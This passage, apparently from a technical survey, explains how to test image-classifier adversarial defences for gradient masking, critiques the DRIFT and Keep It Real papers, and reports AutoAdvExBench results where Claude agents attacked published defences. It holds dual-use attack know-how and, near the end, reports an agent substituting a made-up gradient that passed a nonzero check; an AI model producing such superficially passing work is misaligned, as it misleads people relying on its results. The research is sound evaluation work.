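Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. A ballot classifier has only two classes, so it has no third score, and Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator, leaving z_other − z_y. The slope of this difference is always +1 with respect to the wrong class's score and −1 with respect to the correct one's, however confident the network is, so the gradient no longer vanishes at the output.

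At a radius of 255/255, the network trained on clear marks had 100% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the new loss.

Checks based on outputs might have missed this problem. If the probability stays at exactly 1 after a small change to the image, finite differences are also zero, and Square has no basis for choosing one change over another. The tester has to use the raw scores for these checks as well.

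### Comparing the gradient with the loss

A more direct test is to ask whether the gradient predicts what the loss actually does. The slope check in *DRIFT* does this along a random direction v of length 1. The predicted slope is v multiplied by the gradient, and the measured slope is

(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

The distance η was 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. The median difference between the predicted and measured slopes was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on η, and the paper presents this as evidence that the gradients are informative.

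Those differences are small, but so are the slopes being checked. The median gradient length was 1.67. If the classifier takes the usual 224 × 224 colour images, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/388 of that length, or about 0.004. The error is therefore at least as large as the slope itself, so a gradient of all zeros might have scored about as well.

The check also used BPDA, with the identity in place of the filters' derivative. Matching slopes would have shown that the identity is a good approximation over very short distances, while a mismatch could come from a misleading gradient or just a poor substitute. Either way, the check didn't test the filters' own gradient, which was available because the filters are ordinary differentiable layers. Attacks using that gradient were also stronger. On the ResNet, PGD left 60.19% accuracy with the identity and 53.78%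 with the exact derivative, and the other three backbones showed the same pattern.

A more useful version would use the exact gradient, follow the attack's direction, and measure the change over the whole radius. On the ripple, the exact gradient predicts that an FGSM step of 8/255 will gain 0.082 per pixel, but it gains only 0.005. Ordinary networks are curved too, so some disagreement is normal, but a sixteenfold difference would be easy to notice.

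A simpler weakness in DRIFT's robustness figures is that the main tests averaged the gradient over only five random draws. With a vision transformer at 4/255, accuracy fell from 57.62% with five draws to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. Since the defence picks one of only four filters, an attacker could get the exact average by computing the gradient once through each. Five random draws include all four filters less than a quarter of the time.

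### Why no checklist is enough

All of these checks test the quality of the gradient. Even with a perfect gradient, an attack can fail because it maximises the wrong objective.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers of each had already tried to test it with adaptive attacks. Some of the attack strategies worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have been enough to break all thirteen.

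The checks above should catch defences like k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen. This defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, so the loss jumps whenever a small change in the image changes which outputs are kept. An attack got past it by estimating the gradient from the loss at many nearby points.

Another defence tries to reject adversarial images. It accepts an image only if random noise doesn't change its predicted label but a short gradient attack does. An attacker therefore needs a misclassified image that passes both tests. Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss, which moves the image so far past the decision boundary that a short attack can't change the label again, so the defence rejects it. This can happen even when the gradient is accurate. The attacker needs a different objective, and seeing that requires understanding the defence.

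Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Checking for the five signs has the same limitation as running any package of attacks. Finding one of the signs is a good reason to look for a fault, but a defence that shows none of them may still have another kind of weakness.

### Compression that rebuilds a realistic picture

*Keep It Real* makes the best case so far that a front end other than a slow diffusion model can give an ordinary classifier some real robustness. Its front ends are neural networks for image compression. An encoder turns the picture into a short code, a decoder rebuilds the picture from that code, and the classifier labels the rebuilt picture.

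Designers can train such a network for low distortion, which keeps the rebuilt image close to the original, or for realism, which makes its outputs look like natural photographs. Low-distortion models tend to blur detail they can't store, while realistic models generate a plausible substitute, such as a new texture for leaves. The paper's hypothesis is that this substitution replaces some of the attacker's changes with natural-looking detail.

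The researchers attacked several compression models placed in front of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. CRDR is a single network with an adjustable realism setting. Hyperprior and ELIC are designed for low distortion, and HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior. For JPEG, the "exact" attack used the gradient of a smooth version of JPEG. The last column shows BPDA with a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate the compression. The attack radius is 4/255.

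| Front end | No attack | Front-end-blind PGD | PGD, exact gradient | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
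| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of masking. PGD with its exact gradient had no effect, and even the front-end-blind attack did much better. Replacing the gradient with random numbers made almost no difference. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.22% with random numbers and 78.92% with the real gradient.

CRDR with high realism behaves differently. It kept most of its accuracy under both substitutes, but the exact gradient was the stronger attack and left 35.88%. That came from only ten steps. On a sample of 5,000 images at the same radius, more steps lowered accuracy further:

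| PGD steps, exact gradient | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

The realistic model kept about a third of its accuracy at 4/255, and at 8/255 the 400-step attack reduced it to 6.46%.

Still, 19% is well above zero, and there are good reasons to think some of this robustness is real. Accuracy barely changed between 200 and 400 steps. The same 400-step attack reduced accuracy with JPEG to 0.26%, so it was strong enough to break a front end that offers little protection. CRDR is deterministic, so randomness in its output can't explain the result. It is also fast, taking 1.5 seconds for 100 images where one diffusion purifier takes over an hour, which made it practical to run a long attack on thousands of images. The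 comparison between low and high realism is fairly clean because both settings belong to a single network. MRIC, another model with such a setting, showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 26.68% at low realism and 39.00% at high realism after ten steps.

Realism is evidently not sufficient, since HiFiC is realistic and fell to 11.83% in ten steps.

The paper goes further and concludes that gradient masking does not explain the robustness. It argues, in part, that because PGD breaks CRDR at larger radii, the accuracy that remains at smaller radii must be genuine. That doesn't follow, because a partly wrong gradient would produce the same pattern. In the linear example above, an attack using a gradient with 57% of its signs right has 14% of the full effect. At a radius of 16/255, it is as strong as a perfect attack at 2.3/255, which may well be enough to fool an ordinary classifier. At 4/255,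 it is as strong as a perfect attack at 0.6/255, which may not be.

There are also some direct signs of masking. The attack on high-realism CRDR worked slightly better when it took its gradient from a less realistic setting of the same network, which lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 23.92% to 21.18%. The loss around an image also varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, at either level of realism. The paper correctly points out that raising the realism did not make the loss rougher, but that only shows that the two settings mask to a similar degree.

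One piece of evidence for masking is weaker than it looks because it compares attacks with different numbers of steps. At a radius of 16/255, the U-Net attack left 7.98% accuracy after 100 steps, and the exact-gradient attack left 13.93% after ten. The paper suggests that the exact gradient becomes less reliable at large radii, but with 100 steps the exact-gradient attack left 2.54%.

The 19% could still be too high. The paper reports no query attack, such as Square, on the defended model, and nearly all its attacks maximised cross-entropy. The researchers used gradients from other realism settings only in ten-step attacks. A natural next test would be a 400-step attack that combined those gradients, or one with a different loss.

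Even if the figure holds, the protection is small next to that of adversarial training. In the paper's tests, eleven of the best adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench had 58% to 71% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Adding CRDR lowered each model's accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points.

### Agents that attack defences

Carlini and Tramèr later helped test whether AI agents could do the work that their 2020 paper had called impossible to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defence, an agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images. The attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original value.

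The researchers split the task into four stages. The agent first gets the defended model to run on an image, then makes it differentiable, then attacks it with FGSM to see whether the gradient is useful, and finally extends the attack to PGD. Carlini and colleagues say that making the model differentiable is often the hardest part of an attack. The table shows for how many of the 51 published defences two of Anthropic's language models completed each stage.

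| Stage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 6 | 11 |

The paper reports final success rates of 13% for the older model and 21% for the newer one. On the simplified defences, the older model had the higher rate, at 75% compared with 54%.

Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 defences to run, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of TensorFlow. Claude failed on another nine at the differentiability stage, nearly always because the defence contained an operation with no obvious differentiable version, and on nine more because the gradient it produced was useless for FGSM. In one case, the agent had wrapped an operation that was hard to differentiate in a made-up gradient that returned the sum of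 the input pixels. The code ran and the gradient was not zero, so a test for missing gradients would not have caught the problem.

When FGSM worked but PGD did not, the cause was a gradient that the agents could follow but did not lead to adversarial images. The agents never found the right fix.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models for the conference version of the paper. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. All the models tested were released in 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do.
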